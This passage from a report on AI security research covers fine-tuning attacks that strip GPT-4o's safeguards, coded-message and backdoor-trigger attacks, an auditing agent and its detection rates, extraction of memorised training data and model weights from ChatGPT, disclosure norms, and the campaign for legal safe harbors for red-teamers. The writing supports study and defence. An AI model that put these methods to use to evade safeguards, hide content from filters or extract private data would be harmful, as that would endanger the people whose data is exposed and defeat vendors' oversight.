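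Kazdan and colleagues also tried several older methods on GPT-4o, with little success. These included the obedience attack that Qi and colleagues had used against GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI blocked the openly harmful data, and the other methods succeeded between 1.3 and 6 per cent of the time, less often than the same requests succeeded on the unaltered model. The researchers suspected that OpenAI moderated customised models more strictly. An attacker now needed a new method and tens of dollars, whereas 10 crude examples and 20 cents had been enough in 2023, though some of the difference in cost may reflect higher prices for training newer models.

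Kazdan and colleagues contacted OpenAI and Anthropic soon after discovering the flaw. OpenAI paid them a $2,000 bug bounty, and Anthropic acknowledged the attack as a new vulnerability. The paper includes a short statement about each company, which that company endorsed. According to these statements, OpenAI's fine-tuning team and Anthropic confirmed that they understood the vulnerability and allowed the researchers to publish. Neither statement gives a date or mentions a fix.

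This is more than OpenAI's standard reply of 2023, because it confirms that the responsible team read and understood the report. But publishing with a vendor's "permission" departs from CERT/CC's practice, which gives the vendor a deadline and leaves the finder free to publish. A bounty's rules may require such consent. If either company had refused, the researchers would have had to keep quiet or publish against its wishes, and the public might never have learned of the flaw. It is also odd for a vendor to approve the publication of an attack without announcing a fix. The companies may have thought that these models could do little damage, or that openness would produce better defences, but they did not explain their reasoning.

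The attack still worked later that year. In October 2025, Egler, Schulman and Carlini used eight known attacks, including this one and the 2023 obedience attack, to alter models through OpenAI's service (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*). All eight got past OpenAI's existing defences on at least one of the models used (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1).

The success of the obedience attack seems to contradict Kazdan and colleagues, who had found it useless against GPT-4o. Perhaps OpenAI protected some models better than others, as it had in 2024. If so, a customer who wanted to attack the service could choose an older model, though it would be less capable.

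### What the vendors checked

Murphy and colleagues compared the services in July 2025.

| Vendor | How customers fine-tuned | Models that FAR.AI altered | Did the service screen training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own service | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and smaller versions | Yes |
| Anthropic | Amazon's Bedrock cloud service | Claude 3 Haiku | Yes |
| Google | Google's Vertex AI cloud service | Gemini 1.5 Pro, 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash | No |

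These vendors have since released much stronger models, and their 2025 arrangements do not show which of the newer models customers may fine-tune. Prices and size limits were not a major obstacle at the time. Kazdan and colleagues reported that in January 2025 OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of training text and accepted up to 8 gigabytes of data, while Google accepted 4 megabytes at a time. Ten examples fit easily within either limit.

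Screening the training data is the most obvious defence, and Google had no good reason to omit it. FAR.AI reported in February, and again in July, that Google did not block harmful data. But screening works only as well as the filter. When Qi and colleagues ran 100 openly harmful requests through OpenAI's public moderation tool in 2023, it flagged 17 of them and 21 of the matching answers. GPT-4, given OpenAI's policy and asked to grade the same material, flagged all 100 examples. OpenAI already had a model that could have made a much better filter, though running it on every customer's data would have cost more. Neither GPT-4 nor the moderation tool flagged the obedience examples, because they contained nothing harmful. Screening also requires the vendor to inspect data that a customer may regard as confidential.

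A vendor can also add its own safety examples to whatever the customer submits. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 of these with 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8 to 23 per cent. Against the obedience attack, 10 safety examples reduced the rate from 87.3 to 13 per cent. This takes little effort, but both altered models remained far less safe than the original. It is also unclear how much safety data a vendor could add before customers' models became noticeably worse at their intended tasks.

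An attacker can also evade tests of the finished model by hiding the change behind a secret trigger, known as a backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a few secret words. It answered forbidden requests harmfully 63.3 per cent of the time with those words and 4.2 per cent without them, close to the original model's 1.8 per cent. A vendor that runs a standard set of test questions will almost certainly miss such a backdoor.

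Checking the answers avoids this difficulty, because the harmful text must eventually appear there for the attacker to use it. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their attacks on the three closed models, and that developers "barely seem to be even trying to defend their fine-tunable models". The criticism was fair for those attacks, but more elaborate ones can also get past a filter. Kazdan and colleagues tested this on an open Llama 3 model. A publicly available classifier cut the success rate of the obedience attack from 73 to 11 per cent, but that of their own attack only from 56 to 47 per cent. As a separate defence, they had the unaltered model write the first few words of every answer, so that the answer would usually begin with a refusal. This reduced the success rates to 14 per cent for the obedience attack and 48 per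 cent for theirs.

The remaining option is to restrict access. Anthropic did this to some extent, as the strongest model it opened to fine-tuning was Claude 3 Haiku, a small one. Restricting fine-tuning to weaker models limits the possible harm, since removing a model's safeguards does not give it new knowledge or skill. Murphy and colleagues recommend that vendors measure what a model could do with no safeguards, and offer fine-tuning only if they can show that even this version could not cause severe harm. The advice is sound as long as nobody has a reliable defence, but as models improve, vendors would have to withhold fine-tuning from more and more customers with legitimate uses for it.

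### An agent that inspects customised models

Egler, Schulman and Carlini built an AI agent that audits each fine-tuning job to detect attacks before the customer can use the altered model. The agent can read the training data, question the model before and after training, run a standard set of harmful requests and write small programs. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the vendor blocks any job that scores above a chosen threshold.

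The agent's main advantage is that it can adapt its questions to what it finds. In one type of attack, the customer teaches the model a secret code, then uses it for both questions and answers so that ordinary filters can't decode them. In one audit, the agent worked out the code from three training examples and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, and the altered one gave instructions.

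The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent. They could not use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because Anthropic's safeguards made it refuse to work with coded messages or material on weapons. A vendor would presumably exempt its own auditor from such safeguards, but outsiders who want to study these defences usually cannot get an exemption.

The team had the agent audit each model 20 times, covering the eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2 per cent of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected 23.1 per cent when it could only read the training data and 19.4 per cent when it could only run the standard harmful requests. The full set of tools therefore works much better than either of those two checks, which OpenAI was using in 2024, at least as this agent performed them.

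However, the 56.2 per cent figure depends on allowing a single false alarm, since the harmless jobs account for only 100 audits and the false-alarm rate was 1 per cent. When the threshold was raised to avoid that false alarm, the agent with the same tools detected only 6.2 per cent of the attacks. With a smaller set of tools, it detected 45.3 per cent. A vendor would need to test many more harmless jobs before it could choose a threshold with confidence.

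Even a true false-alarm rate of 1 per cent could be a problem for a large service. Suppose that customers submit 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are attacks. The agent would catch about 56 of the attacks and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so one alarm in 19 would be genuine. Having people review the flagged jobs would take much less work than reviewing all 100,000, but about 44 attackers would still get their fine-tuned models.

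Some of the false alarms may also be partly right. Egler and colleagues attribute some of the agent's errors to real weaknesses it found in models that customers had fine-tuned without meaning harm. Qi and colleagues described this side effect of fine-tuning in 2023. The vendor must then either release a model that is less safe than the original or withhold one that the customer has already paid to train.

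## Data extraction from ChatGPT and the norms for publishing attacks

Few of the researchers who attacked fine-tuning services said when they told the vendors. Two overlapping teams, mostly from Google DeepMind, documented their 2023 and 2024 attacks on commercial models more clearly. One team recovered text that ChatGPT had memorised, and the other recovered part of the weights of OpenAI's models. Both gave the vendors 90 days' notice before publishing, a period borrowed from software security.

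### Training data from ChatGPT

Language models memorise some of their training text, which may include private information. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the memorised text an outsider could recover. When they tried an ordinary method on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), only 0.02 per cent of the output belonged to passages copied from web text they had collected. They then found a kind of repetitive request that made the model abandon its conversational style and reproduce training data about 150 times as often.

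OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the researchers needed a way to tell memorised text from invented text. They combined several public collections of web text into one of nine terabytes, and counted a passage as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched text in it. Matches this long are unlikely to be coincidental. When the researchers checked newly written news articles, they found no accidental overlap of more than 25 tokens.

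The researchers recovered over 10,000 different passages for $200. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found that 16.9 per cent contained memorised details. The true rate of copying was probably higher than they could measure automatically, because a manual web search found copies of 150 out of 494 outputs, while their own collection contained only 70. They estimated that a larger budget would yield about a gigabyte of text, but this is much less certain because it assumes that ChatGPT's output follows the same pattern as that of GPT-Neo 6B, an open model.

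The result is limited as evidence about privacy because the researchers could confirm a passage only by finding it in public sources. The personal details they confirmed were therefore already public. The danger is greater when a developer trains a model on confidential records, and Nasr and colleagues warned against using language models for privacy-sensitive purposes "without extreme safeguards".

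Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another attack, according to the team's public summary, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. The team understood what it had found only on 31 July, when it compared the output with a public dataset. It sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. It also sent drafts to the developers of the open models in the study.

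The researchers justified the 90-day deadline only by calling it standard. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability hunters, made this deadline widely known. The team allows only 7 days if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, and the Zero Day Initiative, another large programme, allows 120. These periods suit a company that has to write and test a software patch, and nobody based them on how long it takes to repair a language model. OpenAI could probably have blocked the repetitive request within days, but removing the memorised text might have required training a new model.

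OpenAI chose the quicker remedy. When a reporter tried the attack for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused the request. 404 Media later reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as a violation of its terms of service and content policy. But in The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*, a reporter found that the attack still worked through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which also sells access to OpenAI's models. This was one person's test, but it suggests that the team published while some customers could still use the attack. Anyone who reports a flaw to a model's developer also needs to know which other companies run the model.

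Nasr and colleagues wrote that the finding was now safe to share, and they withheld almost nothing about the method. The paper contains the prompt, an unedited transcript of a successful attack and the 100 longest passages recovered.

In their summary, the researchers distinguished the exploit, which is the particular request, from the vulnerability, which is the model's tendency to memorise text and reveal it when the model leaves its conversational style. A filter stops the exploit, though it has to recognise several versions of the request, since Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye* describes two ways of making it and combinations of both. The vulnerability remains, and another method may expose it. The team published a sequel in 2024, which *Extracting Memorized Training Data via Decomposition* (2024) lists as "Extracting (even more) training data from production language models".

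### The last layer of a commercial model

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that extracts information belonging to the vendors. To choose each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 of them for GPT-4. It calculates these scores by combining a much shorter list of internal numbers with a fixed table of weights, the model's last layer. If the list has 2,048 numbers, the 100,000 scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. Someone who sees enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of the list, known as the model's width, and reconstruct the table in a mathematically equivalent form.

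Vendors did not show customers the complete scores, but OpenAI and Google offered two optional features that could be used together to calculate the missing scores. One showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The team tested five OpenAI models.

| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer | Width |
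|---|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 | 1,024 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 | 2,048 |
| babbage-002 | $2 | $12 (estimate) | 1,536 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) | withheld |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) | withheld |

The estimates are for attacks that the researchers chose not to carry out, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. It asked the team not to publish the two widths for GPT-3.5, which it was still selling, while the three older models were already obsolete. The team deleted all data from the attack.

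OpenAI had agreed to the extraction in advance, and one of the researchers, Eric Wallace, worked there. Such permission was unusual. Carlini and colleagues wrote that they tested only these five models because they could not get advance permission for any others, although Google's PaLM 2 was also vulnerable. Few vendors had said they wanted such reports. The first academic paper on extracting a model appeared in 2016, but no vendor included such attacks in its disclosure policy until Google and Microsoft did in 2023, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025).

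The researchers gave their timeline in a web summary, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). They had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial services. They built a working attack in November and notified the vendors in December. Google changed its service after the 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out later that month. The team also wrote to vendors it believed were safe, in case a variant of the attack worked on their systems.

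Google and OpenAI both restricted the use of the two features together. Carlini and colleagues also describe slower versions of the attack that use only one of the features, which they found cost about ten times as much. At that price, extracting babbage's last layer would still have cost only about $120, so the change protects large models more than small ones. Removing the second feature altogether would have been safer, but customers had legitimate uses for it. Anthropic had never offered it and was not vulnerable.

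The researchers released code as well as the paper. According to a copy of the code's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, one of the tools worked on OpenAI's service only before 3 March 2024. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes that limit to the mathematics of what an outsider can observe, so a cleverer version of the same attack is unlikely to overcome it.

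### What conferences require

In its 2027 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, requires authors to "disclose vulnerabilities" to the vendor "no later than the rebuttal deadline", the date by which they must answer the reviewers' questions. Authors who have not done so when they submit the paper must explain why and describe their plan for telling the vendor. The organisers allow more time only in exceptional situations, and reviewers may treat a failure to disclose as grounds for rejection.

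The symposium also has a research ethics committee, which examines papers that reviewers flag and can recommend rejecting them. Authors who tested live systems must explain how they limited harm and disruption, and those who built a new attack must discuss how others could misuse it. But the disclosure rule only requires authors to notify the vendor, so a paper can appear before the vendor has fixed anything.

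USENIX Security, another of the main conferences, has relaxed its ethics requirements. For 2026 it required a separate page analysing how the research might affect everyone with a stake in it, according to *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025). IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026* adds that authors had to attest that they had considered the ethics of their work. For 2027 the ethics appendix is "no longer mandatory (but is strongly encouraged)", according to USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026). The organisers expect papers that use established methods to need little ethical analysis, but they can still reject a paper on ethical grounds.

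Conferences also want researchers to share their data and code so that others can check the results, which for an attack paper may mean sharing the attack. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who do not share these materials publicly and permanently risk immediate rejection. The calls for papers are less strict. The USENIX (2026) call let authors explain why they could not provide something, and the 2027 call lists "adversarial risk" as an acceptable reason for withholding it from the public. The 2027 call also asks authors to give the material to reviewers in confidence if at all possible. This is a sensible compromise because reviewers can check the attack independently before publication, although later readers have to trust them.

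USENIX also lets authors request an embargo on an accepted paper until the symposium opens. A paper from the first round of 2027, whose final version is due on 14 January, could be held back for nearly seven months, until 11 August. The embargo then ends whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw.

Machine learning adopted these customs later, partly through the same people. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), the researchers broke thirteen published defences and told the inventors before publishing the paper. The inventors of twelve replied and confirmed the results. The researchers explained that computer security had settled on this practice "after decades of debate". Disclosure was easier for them than for someone attacking ChatGPT, because they knew of no deployed system that relied on these defences.

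The paper by Carlini and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, explains in its impact statement how the team handled disclosure. In other machine-learning papers, researchers fill in a checklist. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of how to detect jailbreaks, reproduces a checklist question about safeguards "for responsible release of data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Its researchers answered that the question did not apply because they had released no models, datasets or attack prompts. Someone who had jailbroken a commercial chatbot and kept the prompts private could give the same answer without contacting the vendor. The question was evidently written for people who release something dangerous, and is a poor test of whether researchers have reported a flaw in somebody else's product.

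Evidence on how often researchers report flaws to vendors is thin, and little of it concerns AI. *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (2025) reviews all 1,154 papers published at the top security venues in 2024. The papers often discussed disclosure but seldom weighed the harm of the research against its benefits. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 security papers with 19 papers on privacy violations. Only 4 of the privacy papers reported telling the responsible party. The sample is small, but the difference between the two fields matters for cases like ChatGPT's memorised text, which a researcher could present as either a security flaw or a privacy violation. Security reviewers would expect the researcher to report it to OpenAI, but privacy reviewers might not.

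### What researchers leave out

Most researchers who redact an attack report the general technique and its success rate but withhold the exact wording. The team that published the 2023 suffix attack, for example, withheld some of its suffixes. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards weaken over long conversations, likewise names the types of framing that worked on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but withholds the prompts, which the researcher offered on request to people who wanted to replicate the tests. The researcher did not warn the vendors, because the same types of framing were already in the literature and the study had found no new technical flaw.

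This reasoning is common but only partly convincing. A vendor may know that a type of attack exists without knowing that it works on its latest model, and the researcher would have needed to send only an email to report it.

Sometimes redaction would defeat the purpose of the research. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares a well-known jailbreak with the language of coercive relationships, reproduces the jailbreak because the analysis depends on its wording. The researchers argued that it already circulated freely among people who make jailbreaks but that few others had studied it. Reproducing it gives attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere.

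Redacting prompts gives less protection than it seems to when a paper describes the method well. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into working programs, so an attacker without the original prompt may need only some computing time to reproduce the attack.

Carlini and colleagues published their method but withheld the widths they found for GPT-3.5. This protected OpenAI's commercial secrets and let anyone study the attack, but outsiders could not check the widths and had to rely on OpenAI's confirmation, although Finlayson and colleagues had independently found the same weakness at about the same time.

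### Whether publication brings repairs

Carlini and colleagues argued that "openly discussing vulnerabilities that have practical impact is an important strategy" for long-term safety, because a vulnerability exists whether or not anyone reports it, and malicious people are also likely to find the simple ones. Both cases support the last point. Several people posted about ChatGPT's odd response to repetitive requests in early August 2023, weeks before OpenAI received the draft, so the trigger was already public during the embargo. They did not realise that the output was training data, which was the part the embargo kept secret. Finlayson and colleagues found the second flaw before Carlini's team had published. A finder should therefore assume that an embargo delays attackers for a limited time, and consider how easily others could make the same discovery.

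Some evidence also supports the claim that publication forces vendors to act. Google and OpenAI had known about the attack since December but restricted the two features around the time the 90 days ran out. The date seems to have mattered, whether they needed that long or timed the change to the paper's release.

Publication had a narrower effect in a 2025 exchange with OpenAI, where it prompted a reply but not the fix. A security researcher writing as requilence (2025) emailed OpenAI on 29 May to report that one of its models had apparently leaked another customer's data, and received an automatic acknowledgement. No person answered a second email on 10 June. On 15 July the researcher published a warning on the forum Hacker News, and OpenAI's security team replied the next morning that a fix was already in place.

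The reply also corrected the researcher's account. A technical fault had given the model an empty input, and the model had invented its answer, so nobody's data had leaked. The researcher apologised. Publication let someone check the claim, but only after the public had read it. OpenAI could have prevented the false alarm by answering either email, and an independent tester could not easily have found the error without the company's records.

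Vendors may also leave an attack unfixed after it is published. *Dark LLMs* (2025) found that many leading models were still vulnerable to a jailbreak that had been on Reddit for more than seven months. The researchers used it to develop a universal jailbreak, which they reported to several vendors. Some never replied, and others said that jailbreaks fell outside their bug bounties. The older attack was already public, so secrecy offered no protection against it, but the publicity had not put enough pressure on vendors to fix it. Bai and Wu (2023) observed a similar problem in ordinary software, where vendors may delay acting on vulnerability reports or ignore them completely.

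The difference may depend partly on who is embarrassed and how burdensome the fix is. The attack on ChatGPT produced real phone numbers, and newspapers could explain it in a sentence. The theft of a model's last layer exposed the vendors' own secrets, and they could hinder it by restricting two features that most users had never heard of. A jailbreak mostly endangers people other than the vendor, and blocking it may make the product more annoying. These are only a few cases, and the researchers in the first two had colleagues or contacts at the companies, which most independent testers lack.

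The case against publishing is strongest for the memorised text. The attack was cheap, and the people whose details ChatGPT revealed had not agreed to the test, received no warning and had no way to protect themselves. Nasr and colleagues exposed them to some additional risk by printing the complete request while it apparently still worked through Azure. Readers would have lost little if the researchers had delayed briefly to check the other services, or had described the attack without including the request. However, the request was so simple that others could probably have reconstructed it from a vague description, and the complete version let reporters find out within hours where it still worked.

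Publishing the attack also corrected a false impression from the standard tests of the time, which had made ChatGPT appear about 50 times more private than any earlier model the team had studied. Companies deciding whether to train such a model on confidential records needed to know that this figure was wrong, whether or not OpenAI had blocked the attack.

### When a fix will not end the embargo

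Vendors can usually block only the known versions of an attack on a language model, so researchers cannot wait for a complete repair before publishing. The 90 days given to OpenAI in 2023 were still useful because they allowed the company to install a filter before the attack prompt was published. Waiting for OpenAI to eliminate memorisation would have delayed publication indefinitely, since every model the researchers studied had memorised some text.

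*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised this problem before ChatGPT existed, asking whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which might make private disclosure of each new flaw unnecessary. That reasoning works for the general fact that a chatbot can be jailbroken, which its vendor already knows, but it works badly for a specific, cheap method that the vendor could block in a week. Someone who finds such a method can publish the type of weakness and its success rate immediately, and withhold the working attack until the vendor has had time to add a filter.

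Some researchers now wait without setting a date. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that coded messages can jailbreak commercial models without altering them first. The team reported the flaw to OpenAI on 20 May 2026 and heard back within days. Google did not answer two reports sent through its Gemini chatbot the same day. At Anthropic, the team got no meaningful response through the official route, so it wrote to individual researchers whose addresses it found on their papers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* complains that many vendors provide no official way to report a jailbreak.

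The team withheld its findings "for now" because such attacks are "inherently complex to fix". That caution is understandable, but difficulty is a weak reason for an open-ended embargo. Customers are exposed for longer when a flaw is hard to fix, so they have a greater need to know about it. A vendor that has not answered also gains nothing from the delay, since it may not have read the report. The team could have given Google a fixed publication date and moved it if Google asked for time to do something specific.

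Most of the remaining reasons to delay publishing an attack don't apply to open models, because nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. The attack on the last layer is harmless against open models, because anyone can read their weights directly. Carlini and colleagues used such models to check that their method worked. Extracting memorised text from open models can still do harm, however. Nasr and colleagues recovered such text with existing techniques, and the drafts they sent to the developers could not help people who were already running the models.

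Advance notice might still help a developer build a better successor, if someone knows what to change. One possible change is to remove duplicate documents from the training data, so that each passage appears less often. Pythia, a family of open models, includes versions trained with and without this step. In the larger pair, the model trained after duplicates were removed produced slightly more memorised text (0.596 per cent of its output) than the one trained with duplicates left in (0.548 per cent).

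## The campaign for a safe harbor for independent researchers

Anyone who opens an account with a vendor accepts its terms of service, including a usage policy that lists what customers may not do with the model. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech has to ask it for some, which the policy usually forbids whatever the reason. The vendor can then close the account or take legal action. In March 2024, 23 researchers asked vendors for safe harbors that would protect good-faith testers from both.

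### What the law allows

Two American laws add to the risk researchers take when they break a vendor's terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it has authorised. A vendor could argue that a jailbreak does this, though it is unclear whether a court would agree. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, as the Federal Register (2024) summarises it, generally forbids getting around technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. To use this law, a vendor would have to argue that its safeguards control access to such a work. Violating either law can also be a crime.

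In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The department defines this as testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make systems safer. The policy helps someone who finds a way into other customers' accounts, but it may not cover someone who gets a chatbot to produce racist text, because vendors and testers disagree about whether that is a security flaw. The policy binds only prosecutors, so a company can still sue a researcher.

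Some tests are legally risky whatever the vendor promises, because a company cannot waive criminal law. In certain jurisdictions it is a crime to knowingly generate some kinds of content, particularly images and video, even for research.

### Suspended accounts and unclear rules

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, collected evidence that these risks affect research. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection (which made the chatbot Pi) and the image generator Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check the number or causes of the suspensions.

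The artist Reid Southen found that Midjourney had what he and the scientist Gary Marcus called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned him, and he opened two more accounts to finish the work. The company banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also changed its terms to threaten a permanent ban or legal action against users who try to infringe copyright. In another clause, it warned people whose deliberate infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

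Longpre and colleagues also compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024.

| Company | Legal protection for testers | Explained how it enforces its rules | Gave reasons for blocking a request | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | No |
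| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, at its sole discretion | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | In general terms | No |
| Inflection | None | No | In general terms | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed adversarial testing, without a legal promise | No | No | No |

The entry for Google is doubtful because the researchers mention a Google safe harbor for security research in their text but not in their tables. The protection listed for Anthropic and Meta is weaker than it seems, because both companies reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. A researcher could follow every rule and still lose the protection.

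The rest of the evidence comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues. Some testers chose milder topics because they feared a ban, or shared their findings only with friends. Many preferred to work on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and attack on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. There was also a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into the company's programme for outside researchers.

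Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that these conversations are an imperfect sample, because they spoke to people who had chosen to do safety research and missed anyone who had given up the idea. This probably led them to underestimate how many people the rules deter, and the true number is unknown. They also note that OpenAI often enforced its rules laxly, which is consistent with the many published attacks on its models. A researcher in 2024 could usually test ChatGPT without losing an account, but could not be sure of that beforehand.

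### Two promises and an open letter

The researchers asked each vendor for two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, the vendor would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed its disclosure policy, and it would no longer be the only judge of good faith. It would treat the research as authorised under anti-hacking law, make no claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waive any terms of service that forbade the work. If a third party sued the researcher, the vendor would make it known that the research had been done in good faith.

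Under the technical safe harbor, the vendor would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would review applications for access independently and promptly, give researchers a transparent way to appeal suspensions, and restore accounts it had wrongly closed. It would also promise not to limit research merely because the results might hurt the company.

Both promises would cover any flaw in an AI system, including every kind of output the usage policy forbids. This was the main change from existing safe harbors, most of which protected someone who broke into an account but not someone who wrote a jailbreak.

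In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would test only the systems the vendor had opened to testing and avoid disrupting them. If a test exposed other people's data, they would stop, report the exposure immediately and delete their copies.

An open letter published on 5 March 2024 turned the proposal into a public campaign. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) quotes its two requests: legal protection for good-faith research, and independent reviewers to decide on researchers' applications so that companies would not choose their own evaluators. According to the Federation of American Scientists, over 350 researchers and advocates signed. Mearian reported in Computerworld that they included professors at MIT and Ivy League universities and executives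 from the AI company Hugging Face and from Mozilla.

Leading AI companies had already pledged at the White House in July 2023 to "incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote that few of them had kept this pledge. Some paid for reports of security flaws, but few encouraged safety research or gave it concrete protection.

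Before the campaign began, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the paper. It did not make clear how far this extension went, and it did not answer when the researchers emailed to ask how its usage policy applied to research.

### Could criminals pose as researchers?

A vendor that promises not to penalise researchers needs a way to tell them apart from malicious users. Someone caught asking a model for ransomware could claim to be testing its safeguards, and an honest tester's requests may look exactly the same.

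Longpre and colleagues reply that the legal protection depends on what testers do, not on who they say they are. A court or the vendor would review the tester's conduct afterward. Anyone who never reported the flaw, or who used the ransomware, would have broken the disclosure policy and lost the protection. Anything that was already illegal would remain illegal. This reply is convincing because the vendor gives up only its right to sue people who followed the rules, and a criminal gains nothing.

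The technical promise is harder to defend in this way, because the vendor has to decide whether to close an account while the suspicious requests are still arriving. If it waits to see whether the user reports a flaw, a criminal may have time to get what he wants. The researchers therefore propose that universities, non-profits or government bodies vet people in advance. Each organisation would get its own access keys, give them to researchers it trusted, and answer for any misuse. They suggest starting with the National AI Research Resource, an American programme that already shares computing resources between AI companies and researchers. Meta had used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as intermediary.

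The researchers sketch a system of registration and appeals for vendors unwilling to share control over access. A researcher would register a study's topic and timetable beforehand. If the vendor's systems flagged the account, the vendor would check whether the requests matched the registered study, and whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution and had followed the disclosure policy. A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and would get a decision within a fixed time, such as 30 days.

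Vetting would probably keep out most criminals, but it would also exclude many of the people who find flaws. Southen was an artist without the backing of a research institution, and Reddit users found some of the first ChatGPT jailbreaks. Under the registration scheme, a vendor could still suspend anyone who had not registered. The scheme best protects university researchers, who already have colleagues and lawyers to call on. A wider scheme would have to accept more risk of misuse, and Longpre and colleagues concede that this trade-off needs more empirical study.

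### The request for a copyright exemption

Some of the researchers who were asking companies for promises also asked the US government to change the law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain activities from section 1201 on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Good-faith security research already had an exemption, and in June 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research on bias in generative AI. The bug bounty company HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics asked the Office to widen the proposed exemption to cover research on other harmful outputs.

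The Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to the Office that such research was valuable. An association of app developers opposed the exemption. Two copy-protection bodies for DVDs and Blu-ray discs also opposed it because they feared it might extend to disc players with AI features.

In October 2024 the Register of Copyrights, Shira Perlmutter, recommended refusing the requested exemption, and the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full (U.S. Copyright Office, *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding*, 2024). Perlmutter considered the research valuable and probably non-infringing. She recommended refusal because, in her view, section 1201 probably did not forbid the research and vendors could still shut researchers out even with an exemption (U.S. Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Rulemaking*, 2024).

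She examined three obstacles that researchers had described:

- **Accounts.** A banned researcher who opens a new account uses a valid password. Most district courts have held that this is not circumvention, even if the account holder breaks the terms of service.
- **Rate limits.** These cap the number of requests a customer can send in a given time. A researcher who spaces out requests is complying with the limit, and OpenAI's own instructions explain how to do it.
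- **Safeguards.** Section 1201 protects measures that require a user to supply something, such as a password, to reach a work. Safety training and filters let through an almost unlimited variety of ordinary prompts, so they probably do not qualify.

On this view, a jailbreak prompt does not disable anything. The system processes it like any other prompt and gives an answer the vendor did not want. Perlmutter thought the 2023 suffix attack came closest to circumvention in the traditional sense, but doubted that even this counted. She was equally doubtful about fine-tuning attacks, partly because customers can weaken a model's safety training by accident.

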